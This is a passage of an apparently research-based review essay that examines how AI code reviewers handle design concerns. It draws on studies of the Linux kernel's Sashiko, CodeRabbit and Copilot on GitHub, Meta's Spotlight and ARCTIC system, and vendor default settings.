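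Two further tests would help distinguish between the explanations: running the planning procedure without the archive, and comparing recall on trade-offs with and without a known precedent. Neither would be expensive, since DesignLore cost about five cents per review.

For now, the most likely explanation is that these agents don't systematically consider alternatives unless something makes them. Past cases may then help by suggesting which alternatives to consider. DesignLore's benefit also depends on the agent. It improved OpenCode's F1 by about 50%, but Claude Code's by only 3.9% when Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

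The kernel is close to a best case for retrieving past design discussions, because its maintainers explain their objections in writing and researchers can trace a patch from its first version to the one that entered the kernel. Building the collection of cases from 8,382 threads cost about $325, so the price would not stop many projects. But a team that settles design questions in meetings has much less to retrieve, and a young project has few earlier questions to draw on. If most of the gain comes from planning and checking, it should carry over to such teams more easily than the archive would.

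The reference answers are also more trustworthy than ordinary review comments because they come from expert maintainers, whose preferred design ended up in the kernel. In projects with less experienced reviewers, the concerns might be easier for an AI reviewer to match, or more arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues tested only memory management, so results could differ even in other parts of the kernel.

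### The same function in June 2026

Zhou and colleagues do not include an AI review of Kartikey's patch, but an AI reviewer read a later series that changed the same function. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced in March that Sashiko would review every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June, Michael Tsirkin sent the tenth version of a 37-patch series that avoids clearing memory that is already zero. One patch made the function Kartikey had fixed skip `folio_zero_user()` when the page was already clear. Tsirkin wrote the series with help from Claude Opus 4.6, and an agent running GPT-5.4 reviewed it.

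The change log, which Stoakes (2026) quotes in *Re*, his reply to the series, lists what Tsirkin changed in response to each reviewer. The entries under Sashiko mostly concern local defects and overlooked cases, such as a table of bits that some processors would have read in the wrong order. At least one concerns a design trade-off. Tsirkin had moved some of the clearing to when a program reserves memory, and after Sashiko's review he moved it back to when the program first uses the memory.

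In the same round, the human reviewer Gregory Price got Tsirkin to change the interface of `alloc_hugetlb_folio`. He removed the `zeroed` argument, which the function had used to report whether the memory was clear, and renamed `addr` to `user_addr`. But version 10 added another `zeroed` argument to a closely related function that the memfd code calls.

Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management maintainer, raised many more design concerns about version 10. When one call grew from `(h, folio, false)` to `(h, folio, false, false)`, he complained about "mystery meat boolean flags", the same objection as to `process(customer, True)` in the invented pull request. He also asked what `zeroed` meant, since the code seemed to use the word for more than one thing. He wrote that the whole approach in the patch to the memfd function probably needed a rework. He also wanted Tsirkin to split the series and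 postpone the changes to huge pages. None of the benchmarks test for these last two concerns.

In April 2026, Stoakes had written that language models are very good at review and could help developers catch many more bugs sooner. His later comments are consistent with AI reviewers finding faults while people question interfaces and scope, but this is only one patch series. The change log also records only the comments that Tsirkin acted on, so Sashiko may have raised interface concerns that he rejected.

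One comment Tsirkin did reject shows a problem with using project history. Sashiko's guidelines include a rule that a certain way of clearing memory is wrong on some processors. Tsirkin replied that the rule was correct for the existing kernel but not for his series, which handled those processors differently. The AI reviewer had the project's knowledge but apparently applied it without checking whether its conditions still held. Zhou and colleagues designed DesignLore's checking step to prevent this kind of mistake.

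### Interfaces that nobody can take back

If Tsirkin's series had been merged unchanged, a later developer could still have removed the `zeroed` argument. The function's callers are all inside the kernel, so one patch can change the function and every call to it. Tsirkin's patch adding an argument to `alloc_hugetlb_folio`, for instance, also updated six calls.

Developers who change a public interface can't update all the calls to it, because those calls are in programs they have never seen. Programs request services from the Linux kernel through system calls, and the kernel documentation's *Adding a New System Call* says that the kernel has to support each new one indefinitely. It lists pairs such as `pipe` and `pipe2`, or `dup2` and `dup3`, in which developers added the second call because they had planned the first poorly. The first call has to stay because existing programs use it.

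The kernel documentation recommends giving even a simple system call an argument for optional flags, so that developers can extend it later without adding a second call. It also recommends rejecting any flag that has no meaning yet. If the kernel ignored unknown flags, some programs would pass them by accident, and giving one a meaning later could break those programs. A system call without these precautions can compile and pass every test of its current behaviour. A reviewer who notices the omission before release can save the project from maintaining two calls permanently.

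Zhou and colleagues don't report separate results for interfaces, so their recall figures don't show how often an AI reviewer would notice a poorly designed system call. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how coding agents treat interfaces in the code they write. The study looked for breaking changes in Python pull requests by people and by five agents, including Codex and Claude Code. These are changes that can stop existing callers from working, such as removing a function or changing its parameters. The researchers' program compared the code before and after each edit and flagged 17 patterns of breaking change.

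| Type of work | Edited files with a possible breaking change: agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Overall, agents broke interfaces about half as often as people, but the two groups did different work. The overall human rate is so close to the human rate for new features that features must account for at least 86% of the files people edited. Agents broke interfaces less often than people in features and bug fixes, but more often in the other three categories, including refactoring, after which callers normally expect everything to keep working.

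Two of the researchers checked 94 of the flagged changes and confirmed that about 95% matched a pattern. But the program can't distinguish an accidental removal from a planned one, or a function that nobody else uses from one that thousands of programs depend on. Someone reviewing an agent's refactoring has to make these distinctions, and the diff often doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

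## AI reviewers in open-source projects

Sashiko reviews patches for one project, the Linux kernel, using kernel-specific guidelines. Many other open-source projects install a general product such as CodeRabbit or GitHub Copilot, which posts comments on pull requests alongside those of human reviewers. The comments are public, so researchers can compare what people and AI reviewers write about and check whether authors then change their code.

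Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 inline conversations in 300 GitHub projects from 2022 to November 2025. An inline conversation is a discussion thread about particular changed lines. AI reviewers started 56% of the threads and people started the rest. The review comments don't show which version of a tool wrote them, so the results apply to products as they were in 2025 rather than to specific models.

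### Design doubts in the form of questions

Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini sort the first comment in each thread into the nine categories from Bacchelli and Bird's Microsoft study. Over 95% of AI comments asked for a code improvement or pointed out a defect. About half of human comments asked for improvements, but 31% of human comments on human-written code were classed as "understanding", which covers questions about why a change was made or how it works. On code written by AI agents, 17% of human comments were in that category.

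One reviewer asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" The reviewer may not have known the reason, but people often ask this way when they suspect that a change is a mistake, because the author may have a good reason that isn't visible in the diff. In the invented pull request, all three design comments contained a question (such as "Do we need this?"), while the comment about the crash was a statement. The crash is a fault whatever the author intended, but whether the shop needs a second reminder depends on facts that the author may know and the reviewer doesn't.

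AI reviewers rarely ask questions. On human-written code, 87.7% of their comments identified a weakness and suggested a fix without asking anything, compared with 31.3% of human reviewers' comments. In total, about 4% of AI comments and 43% of human comments included a question.

Suggesting changes instead of asking questions probably limits which design concerns AI reviewers raise. A reviewer who proposes a better version of a function has usually accepted that the function should exist. To challenge the need for the function without asking about it, an AI reviewer has to assert that it is redundant, and will often be wrong if it knows only part of the system.

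The 31% doesn't measure design review, though. Some of these questions are only requests for information, and Zhong and colleagues don't report how many led the author to change or drop anything. But a classifier would probably label "Do we need this?" as understanding, so studies that use these categories are likely to undercount human design concerns.

Questions can also be requests about scope. In the project agoric-sdk, a human reviewer asked the AI agent that had written a pull request, "Can you split the ymax-planner changes into a separate PR?" (The agent agreed to do it, then turned out to be unable to open pull requests.)

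### Similar shares of improvement comments

Zhong and colleagues found that code improvement was the most common type of comment, ahead of defects, for six of the seven AI reviewers they examined. It made up 49% to 62% of those six products' comments, compared with 49% to 55% for human reviewers. People and AI reviewers differ mainly in the rest of their comments. AI reviewers as a group devoted 40% of their comments to defects. People reviewing human-written code devoted 31% to questions, which leaves at most about 20% for defects and several smaller categories combined.

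Zhong and colleagues then divided the improvement and defect comments into finer types, such as documentation, code organisation and validation. They report only four statistically significant differences from human reviews of human-written code, all small. For example, documentation made up 29% of AI reviewers' improvement comments on agent-written code, compared with 18% of human reviewers' improvement comments on human-written code. None of the four differences involves AI reviews of human-written code, which make up 99% of the AI reviews in the dataset.

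So AI reviewers ask for roughly the same mix of improvements as people do. But these shares don't measure how many of people's particular concerns AI reviewers also raise. AI reviewers could still be missing most of them, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Crupi and colleagues' study.

For the seventh product, Cursor, 99% of comments were about defects, and 86% identified a weakness without suggesting a fix. By contrast, only 20% of Claude Code's comments were about defects. Whether AI reviewers comment on design therefore depends a good deal on which one a project has installed.

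### Three different pictures of CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is one of the six products that mostly suggested improvements. Yet Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, classified 75.9% of its comments as functional and 24.1% as evolvability, almost exactly the reverse of the usual proportions for human reviewers. They labelled 297 comments by hand and used GPT-5.1 to label another 30,776.

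The main reason for the discrepancy is probably the sample. By September 2025, CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 inline comments in the 239 projects that Lin and colleagues studied. They wanted to know how developers reacted, so they kept only the 31,073 comments that had received a reply, about 9%. A developer who likes a suggested rename can apply it without replying, but is likely to reply to a mistaken bug report to correct it. Only five of the 31,073 comments were about naming, which is unlikely to be representative of everything CodeRabbit writes.

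The share of comments counted as design also depends on the categories used. Lin and colleagues' largest functional category covers anything "missing or implemented incorrectly", which could include a request for error handling that the author left out on purpose. They also count interface problems as functional. Under the definition of design used here, about 23% of the comments in their results are design-level (11.6% on solution approach, 7.7% on code organisation and 4.0% on interfaces), though many of the interface comments may concern faulty calls to other software rather than awkward interfaces.

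CodeRabbit puts a heading such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" or "Nitpick" on most of its comments, and these labels provide a check that doesn't depend on replies. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted the headings in 35,248 comments on pull requests by five coding agents. Combining their figures for the five agents gives 36% potential issues and 45% refactoring suggestions or nitpicks.

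| CodeRabbit comments included | Comments asking for improvements | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of inline comments | 49% to 62% (range for six products) | Zhong and colleagues |
| Comments on AI-written pull requests, by CodeRabbit's own headings | 45% | Selvanayagam and Ghaleb |
| Comments that received a reply | 24% | Lin and colleagues |

The proportion of design comments varies with the code under review, even when the product and the labels stay the same. Refactoring suggestions made up 35.0% of CodeRabbit's comments on Claude Code's pull requests but only 10.5% on Copilot's. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note that differences between the pull requests, such as size or programming language, may explain this. A single figure for how much an AI reviewer comments on design is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the code.

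The mix of CodeRabbit's comments may also be changing. In Lin and colleagues' sample, the share of comments on functional issues rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month from September 2023, while the share on code organisation fell by 0.5 points a month.

### Design advice that is valid but unwanted

Developers rejected functional and evolvability comments in Lin and colleagues' sample at nearly the same rate (56.2% and 56.7%), but for different reasons.

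| | Functional | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| Led to discussion between people | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Rejected as invalid | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Rejected although valid | 21.1% | 31.6% |

When developers rejected a functional comment, it was most often because the comment was invalid, usually a false alarm. Rejections of evolvability comments were more often because the developer had deliberately chosen the simpler or less tidy version, or just preferred it. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a new function, and the developer replied that the team didn't want any during the prototype phase. In another, it proposed replacing a series of similar test checks with a loop, and the developer replied that the existing version was readable enough.

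A human reviewer might have asked whether the missing error handling was deliberate. The author could have answered in one line, and nobody would have needed to reject a suggested fix. An AI reviewer that treats every departure from good practice as a fault will keep flagging decisions that the team has already made.

Developers rejected 40.8% of comments about interfaces as invalid, the highest rate of any sizeable category. This is unsurprising, because judging an interface requires knowledge of the code on the other side of it. Across all categories, Lin and colleagues attributed 43% of false alarms to a poor grasp of the system's design and behaviour, another 43% to misreading the code under review, and only 10% to lack of access to other files.

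### How often authors follow the advice

On GitHub, a reviewer can attach replacement code to a comment, and the author can apply it with a click. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line to something closer to the suggested code than to the original, and the change survived until the merge. By this measure, authors adopted 56.5% of human suggestions and 16.6% of AI suggestions.

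Multiplying the adoption rates by the number of suggestions gives a more favourable picture of AI reviewers:

| Type of suggestion | Human suggestions | Adopted | AI suggestions | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% (about 11,900) | 53,501 | 16.8% (about 9,000) |
| Defect | 616 | 53.7% (about 330) | 33,019 | 16.7% (about 5,500) |
| All types | 25,673 | 56.5% (about 14,500) | 88,011 | 16.6% (about 14,600) |

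Almost the same number of suggestions from AI reviewers and from people were adopted, but the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions. Code authors adopted AI reviewers' improvements as readily as their bug fixes. The AI suggestions closest to larger design concerns were the 658 about effects beyond the changed code. These made up under 1% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, and code authors adopted only 6.5% of them.

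These figures cover only concerns that a reviewer can express as replacement text for particular lines, which excludes concerns such as "this belongs in another module." Human reviewers attached code to 21% of the threads they started, while AI reviewers attached it to 57% of theirs. Humans may well save suggestions for cases where they are sure of the fix, which would raise the rate at which theirs are adopted.

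Zhong and colleagues also measured the code before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions. The average AI suggestion added 0.24 lines, compared with 0.09 for the average human suggestion. AI suggestions slightly increased cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, while human suggestions slightly reduced it. Nine of the 111 measures differed significantly, and AI suggestions added more on all nine.

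This is weak evidence that AI reviewers make designs worse, because the two groups of suggestions had different purposes. About 38% of AI suggestions addressed defects, against 2% of human ones, and fixing a defect often means adding a check, which adds a line of code and an execution path. Zhong and colleagues didn't compare suggestions of the same type, and the projects, programming languages and pull request sizes could also differ between the groups. Some comments from human accounts may also contain AI-written text. The average effect is tiny, about 150 extra lines per thousand adopted suggestions, and suggestions from one product, Greptile, reduced complexity by nearly one path each.

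Other studies define uptake differently and get very different numbers. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examines GitHub Actions, programs that a project runs automatically on events such as a new pull request. Four AI review actions, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, had enough comments to analyze. The researchers used two newer language models to judge whether later edits addressed each comment, and used human comments from the same projects and periods as a baseline.

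At the other extreme, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted 37,512 of 53,086 comments by coding agents as useful, nearly all of them from Copilot, Cursor and Codex. They counted a comment as useful if a person had marked its thread as resolved or replied that the problem was fixed. But a thread can be marked as resolved without any change to the code, and the code's author can do this to clear away a comment they disagree with.

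| What counts as uptake | AI comments | Human comments | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later edit resembles the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% | Zhong and colleagues |
| A later edit deals with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60.0% | Sun and colleagues |
| The developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% of comments with a reply | Not measured | Lin and colleagues |
| A person marks the thread resolved or says it is fixed | 71% | Not measured | Cynthia and colleagues |

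The studies in the first two rows are the best evidence because they measure whether the code changed and include a human baseline. Both show a large gap between AI and human reviewers.

### Bad advice, too many comments or ignored bots

Bad advice explains part of the gap. When developers replied to CodeRabbit, they rejected about a third of all comments as invalid. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received replies and found that 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary. Better models seem to help. Sun and colleagues found that developers acted on 5.5% of the specific comments from the action ChatGPT-CodeReview when it used GPT-3.5 models, and on 16.4% when it used GPT-4 models. The projects using each model may have differed in other ways, but Lin and colleagues also found that acceptance of CodeRabbit's comments rose by about half a percentage point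 a month.

However, an unadopted suggestion isn't always a bad one. In another 24.0% of Zhong and colleagues' sample, the developer fixed the problem differently, and in 11.2% the developer claimed a fix, but the researchers found no matching commit. So in about a third of the sample, the developer seems to have accepted the concern but not the proposed code. As with c-CRAB's tests, this probably affects design comments more than others.

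The evidence that AI reviewers post too many comments is weaker. Some projects in Sun and colleagues' study ran ChatGPT-CodeReview only when a developer asked for it, for example by adding a label. Developers acted on 12.8% of its specific comments in those projects and 6.8% in projects where it ran automatically. But a developer who asks for a review is interested in the answer, so the difference may have little to do with volume. The on-request group also had only 86 comments.

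*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) argues that noisy comments contribute to abandoned pull requests. Among pull requests written by coding agents, 45.2% of those reviewed only by automated tools were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. In 60% of the abandoned pull requests that only tools had reviewed, fewer than about a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems. But Chowdhury and colleagues didn't calculate the same figure for the merged ones, which might have been just as noisy. People also probably didn't care much about pull requests that no person had reviewed, and this alone could explain why those pull requests failed.

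There is better evidence that code authors ignore AI comments. Many AI comments are vague, so Sun and colleagues separately analysed those that raised a specific issue. Code authors acted on only 9% of these, compared with 79% of specific human comments. They made no further change to the file after 84% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments, compared with 8% of human comments. Cynthia and colleagues found replies to only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments.

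Authors can ignore an AI reviewer because it usually can't block their pull requests. In Chowdhury and colleagues' data, pull requests reviewed only by automated tools never received a formal approval or request for changes. A human reviewer can withhold approval, so authors have a reason to address even comments they consider pointless. Some of the difference in uptake may therefore reflect the reviewer's authority rather than the quality of the advice.

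Developers with more than about a thousand earlier commits to the project acted on 3.3% of specific AI comments, compared with 16% for those with at most 124. Experienced developers may be quicker to dismiss a bot, or they may make fewer of the mistakes it can catch. But they can be persuaded. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, an AI reviewer suggested testing that thinned-out data kept its original start and end times. An experienced developer objected that rounding would make an exact check fail, then adopted the tool's proposal for a check with a small tolerance. Such exchanges are unusual, since 85% to 87% of the AI-initiated conversations in Zhong and colleagues' dataset ended after the first comment.

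Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because even developers who replied to CodeRabbit accepted only 36.4% of its comments. Most likely, developers receive a lot of wrong or unwanted advice and, since they can safely ignore it, also skip some good advice. None of these studies tested this directly, which would mean posting the same comments under a bot's name on some pull requests and under a human reviewer's name on others, with the participants' prior consent.

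### Faster decisions in 1.02 million pull requests

The same four researchers who compared the review conversations also studied how AI reviewers affect the review process as a whole. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects from May 2022 to February 2026. The researchers divided the projects into three groups by how quickly they had taken up AI reviewers. In two groups, reviews started by an AI agent or involving several agents reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone. In the third group, which had adopted language-model reviewers early and heavily, there was no significant difference.

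Review speed is measured in days to a decision per thousand lines changed. If two pull requests each take two days and one changes twice as many lines, the larger one counts as twice as fast. In the two groups with faster reviews, agents were also more likely to take part in reviews of large changes, so some of the measured speedup may come from dividing by size.

Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, which they measured by "review smells", or signs of a poor review process. Between 69% and 76% of human-only reviews had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. But the increase came mainly from the "Review Buddies" smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A bot set to review every pull request meets that definition automatically. The finding is therefore weak evidence that reviews became worse,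 and it doesn't concern the content of the comments.

A less prominent result is more relevant to design. In 75% to 95% of the agent-started and multi-agent reviews, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person then wrote one short comment. One of these comments was, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." If this pattern is typical, people may be asking fewer of the questions that made up 31% of their comments on human-written code. Zhong and colleagues could check this by applying their earlier comment categories to the comments people write after an agent has commented.

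## AI reviewers inside companies and the instructions they are given

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.2% of the AI reviewer's comments at Meta concern code design, compared with 3.6% of human reviewers' comments. These figures are the strongest evidence against the idea that AI reviewers mostly report local defects. But the human and AI samples were chosen differently, and most of the gap disappears in a fairer comparison.

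The six categories came from 18,000 human review comments, each stored with the original code and the edit that followed. A language model proposed themes and merged overlapping ones over 40 rounds of comparison, and two researchers checked part of the result. "Code design" covers high-level architectural decisions and separation of concerns, which means keeping unrelated jobs in separate parts of a program. "Code quality and maintainability" includes readability and modularity, and "best practices and standards" includes project conventions. In the invented pull request, the objection to the name `process` would probably count as code quality, and the remark about the billing service would probably count as design.

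A language model then read each comment with its code and assigned one or more themes. Maddila and colleagues report no check of these labels against human ones, so nobody knows how reliably the model separated design from maintainability. They applied it to three samples:

- 2,000 random human comments from the 18,000, all of which had led the author to change the code.
- 2,000 random comments by Meta's AI reviewer, whether or not anyone had acted on them.
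- 712 AI comments that engineers had reacted to positively, replied to and acted on.

| Theme | Human comments that led to a change | All AI comments | Accepted AI comments | Accepted share ÷ share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% | 1.8 |
| Code quality and maintainability | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% | 0.8 |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% | 10 |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% | 0.1 |
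| Performance and efficiency | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% | 3.0 |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% | 0.2 |

### Selected comments against unselected ones

The 3.6% figure covers only human comments that authors acted on, while the 16.2% figure includes AI comments that everyone ignored. If engineers act on design comments less often than on bug reports, counting only the comments they acted on will lower the share about design. The 712 accepted AI comments are a closer match for the human sample, and 3.3% of them concern design, nearly the same as the human share.

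The human share before selection could be much higher than 3.6%. If selection shrank it by the same factor as the AI share, it was originally 3.6% × 16.2 / 3.3, or about 18%. In that case, Meta's human reviewers write about design slightly more often than the AI reviewer does.

If the two AI samples came from the same population, they also give a rough estimate of how often engineers accept design comments. A theme's share of accepted comments divided by its share of all comments is its acceptance rate relative to the average. For design this is 3.3 / 16.2, or 0.20, so engineers accepted design comments at about a fifth of the average rate.

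The security figures cast doubt on that assumption. Security makes up 2.0% of all AI comments but 20.1% of the accepted ones, which would mean that engineers accepted security comments at ten times the average rate. Since no acceptance rate can exceed 100%, the average would be at most 10%, and the rate for design at most 2%. Rates that low are possible, because an accepted comment needed a positive reaction and a reply as well as a fix. Still, the tenfold difference suggests that selection depended on more than the quality of the comments. Requiring a reply probably excludes design comments disproportionately, as it seems to have done in Lin and colleagues' CodeRabbit sample.

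The human comments at Meta also differ from the usual pattern. Code quality, best practices and design together make up 30% of them, whereas evolvability issues usually make up about 75% of human review findings. Selecting comments that led to edits can't fully explain the difference, because Beller and colleagues also studied edits made during review and found the usual 75%. Security accounts for 19.1% of the human comments at Meta, a larger share than defects of every kind made up in Bacchelli and Bird's sample from Microsoft. Either Meta's reviews are unusual, or the curation of the 18,000 comments favoured serious problems, or the model applied the labels differently from human researchers.

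Engineers had acted on every comment in both selected samples, so neither gives an acceptance rate. Maddila and colleagues therefore can't establish from these samples that the gap reflects what AI reviewers generate and not what engineers will accept, as they conclude. They also suggest that many of the AI reviewer's design comments may be inaccurate or impossible to act on, because design requires deep knowledge of the codebase. That is plausible, but they didn't have anyone judge the comments.

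The column for all AI comments is still informative by itself, because it comes from a random sample that was not selected by outcome. Only about a quarter of the comments concern correctness, so Meta's AI reviewer comments on more than bugs.

Atlassian's results also suggest that developers act on design comments less often. In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (2025), Goldman, Lin and colleagues found that developers resolved AI comments about readability, bugs and maintainability more often than those about code design. In the company's year-long evaluation, *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026), 38.7% of the tool's comments led to a code change, and human reviewers wrote 35.6% fewer comments.

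### How often Meta's tools match a human concern

Maddila and colleagues also measured how many of the human reviewers' concerns an AI reviewer raised, using 208 AI-assisted changes in which a human reviewer had found at least one real problem. Meta's existing AI reviewer, running on Claude Opus 4.5, matched 3.3% of the human concerns.

That is lower than the 10% that GPT-4 Turbo fully matched in Crupi and colleagues' study, although the two studies defined a match differently. It also covers concerns of every kind, not only design. Maddila and colleagues had excluded human comments that were questions, minor remarks, or concerns that a reviewer couldn't identify from the diff alone. Those rules exclude a comment like "Doesn't the billing service already do this?", both because it is a question and because it depends on code outside the diff.

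Their replacement, Spotlight, also runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and picks out the few parts of a change that most need a person's attention. A first pass proposes parts of the code to look at, and a second discards any that fail one of five tests, such as whether a senior engineer would accept the comment. Spotlight prioritizes correctness, security and performance. Its recall on the same 208 changes was 9.7%.

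Maddila and colleagues want AI reviewers in general to focus more on the concerns engineers act on, rather than spreading their attention across style, best practices and design. This makes sense if the goal is to waste less of engineers' time. But engineers don't act on every useful design comment, so a tool tuned to produce the comments they act on will leave out some useful ones.

### Merging without another engineer's review

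Spotlight is one part of ARCTIC, a system that Meta introduced in stages in spring 2026. Another part measures "drift", the difference between what a developer asked a coding agent for and what the agent produced:

1. A model infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent, the description of the change and any linked documents.
2. A separate agent reads only the code change and lists what it does.
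3. A third step compares the two and gives a score from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100.

The score rises if the agent leaves out something the developer wanted, or adds risky or clearly out-of-scope changes. Drift detection can therefore catch unrelated work inside a change, which is one design-level concern that the review benchmarks neglect. But it doesn't check whether the developer's intent was sound. If the developer at the online shop had asked an agent for a function that reminds customers about unpaid invoices, and the agent had written exactly that, the drift score would be close to 0 even though the billing service already sends the same emails.

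When drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing to look at, authors can review their own change, attest that it is correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague. In late spring, 78 authors a week were completing this attestation. Authors completed it for 37% of eligible changes, and 76% of the attested changes then merged by the faster route. What this does to human oversight is a larger question, but the early safety figures are as follows:

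| Measure | Self-reviewed changes | Standard changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects attributed to the changes since launch | 0 | Not reported |
| Changes later reverted | 0.33% | 0.17% |

Maddila and colleagues consider the revert rate acceptable for an early-access system, but they don't report how many self-reviewed changes it covers, so the doubling is hard to interpret. Chance would easily explain the difference if the 0.33% rate were one revert among 300 changes, but not if it were 30 among 9,000. The self-reviewed changes should also have been safer than average, because the system had selected them for low drift and a clean Spotlight result. Even a revert rate equal to the baseline would therefore have been slightly disappointing.

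Neither measure would detect most design problems. A badly named function or a duplicate of existing code can stay in a project for years without causing a defect that anyone traces back to it, and nobody is likely to revert it within a few weeks.

Spotlight's benchmark results also raise doubts about using its silence as a signal. The benchmark contains the 208 changes with a known problem and 90 clean ones. Maddila and colleagues report that Spotlight correctly judged whether a change needed a comment in 58.2% of the problematic changes and 59.4% of all 298. If the second figure is a simple average, the numbers work out like this:

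- Correct on all changes: 0.594 × 298 ≈ 177
- Correct on problematic changes: 0.582 × 208 ≈ 121
- Correct on clean changes: 177 − 121 = 56 of 90

Spotlight therefore posted nothing on 87 problematic changes and 56 clean ones. Of these 143 changes, 61% contained a problem that a human reviewer had found, compared with 70% of the whole benchmark, so the odds of a problem were only about a third lower when Spotlight posted nothing. Ordinary changes have far fewer problems than those in this benchmark, and ARCTIC also requires low drift.

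### What commercial products look for by default

Meta's engineers chose what their tool should emphasise, whereas companies that buy an AI reviewer get its maker's choices. Those choices could explain why some products post few design comments. The makers' 2026 documentation supports this explanation for only some products.

| Product | Default focus | Default treatment of less serious issues |
|---|---|---|
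| Claude Code review | Bugs that would break production | Posts them as "nits" |
| Codex review on GitHub | Serious issues | Posts only the top two priority levels |
| GitHub Copilot review | Complex logic, security-sensitive code and changes across services | Labels comments high, medium or low |
| Gemini Code Assist on GitHub | Correctness, efficiency, maintainability and security | Hides those of low severity |

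Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents examine a pull request and another step checks their findings against the code's behavior. That step can confirm that a function called `process` crashes on an empty list, but presumably not that `process` is a bad name.

The severity scale doesn't suit design problems either. An "important" finding is a bug that the author should fix before merging, and a "nit" is a minor issue. An awkward interface that forty other functions will soon depend on is neither a bug nor minor. Anthropic's separate command for reviewing code on a developer's own machine covers more, including opportunities to reuse or simplify code. Anthropic's tools can therefore raise different concerns about the same change, depending on where the developer runs the review.

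According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex posts only issues rated P0 or P1 on GitHub, the labels for the most urgent problems. A project can change which issues qualify, for example by instructing Codex to treat typos in documentation as P1.

GitHub offers two levels of effort for Copilot code review. The cheaper level looks for common issues such as bugs, security vulnerabilities and inconsistent style. The default uses a model with stronger reasoning to analyse complex logic, security-sensitive code and changes that affect several services. Neither description mentions names or interfaces, though a change across services will often involve an interface.

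Gemini Code Assist is the clearest counterexample. Google's *Code review style guide* lists poor names, duplicated code, excessive complexity and lack of modularity among the things the tool checks for by default. However, *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub* gives the default severity threshold as "medium", so the tool won't post a naming complaint that it rates as low. Google gives minor refactorings as an example of what a project will stop seeing if it raises the threshold to "high".

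Documentation describes what a company intends its tool to do, but the tool may behave differently. In Zhong and colleagues' open-source data, which ends in November 2025, only 20% of Claude Code's comments were about defects. These projects may have been running Claude Code with their own prompts, before Anthropic offered the current service.

How these products handle replies may matter as much as their stated focus. Human reviewers often raise design doubts as questions, and AI review comments rarely include any. GitHub includes "Ask clarifying questions when code intent is unclear" in a sample set of instructions for Copilot. But GitHub also says that Copilot can't see replies to its review comments and won't answer them. Replies to Claude's comments don't prompt a response either. A human colleague can still read the answer to a question like "Do we need this?", but the tool that posted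 the question can't use the answer to decide whether to pursue the concern.

### Why makers favour certain and serious problems

OpenAI has explained its preference for a small number of reliable comments. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the team that trained the reviewer in GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max argues that developers stop using a noisy tool, however many bugs it could catch. They accepted lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. They estimate the value of posting a finding as:

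P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A correct comment about style can have a negative value by this formula, because the reader spends more time on it than it saves. Here is how it might apply to the invented pull request, with made-up costs in minutes and a cost of 10 for every false alarm:

| Comment | P(correct) | Time saved | Time to check | Value |
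|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function crashes on an empty list | 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 54 − 2 − 1 = 51 |
| `process` needs a clearer name | 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 − 2 − 1 = −0.3 |
| The billing service already sends these emails | 0.3 | 600 | 20 | 180 − 20 − 7 = 153 |

The formula rules out the rename, but it favours the comment about the billing service even though that comment is probably wrong. So a tool can prefer useful comments without avoiding design. The formula is hard to apply, though, because a model has to estimate how much time a design comment would save, which depends on what other developers will build later. A simpler rule, such as posting only findings that are very likely to be correct, would discard the most valuable comment in the table.

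Trębacz and colleagues also show that instructions change how an AI reviewer behaves. They tested guidelines ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. When asked for more findings, the reviewer caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. They measured this effect only for bugs, not for design concerns.

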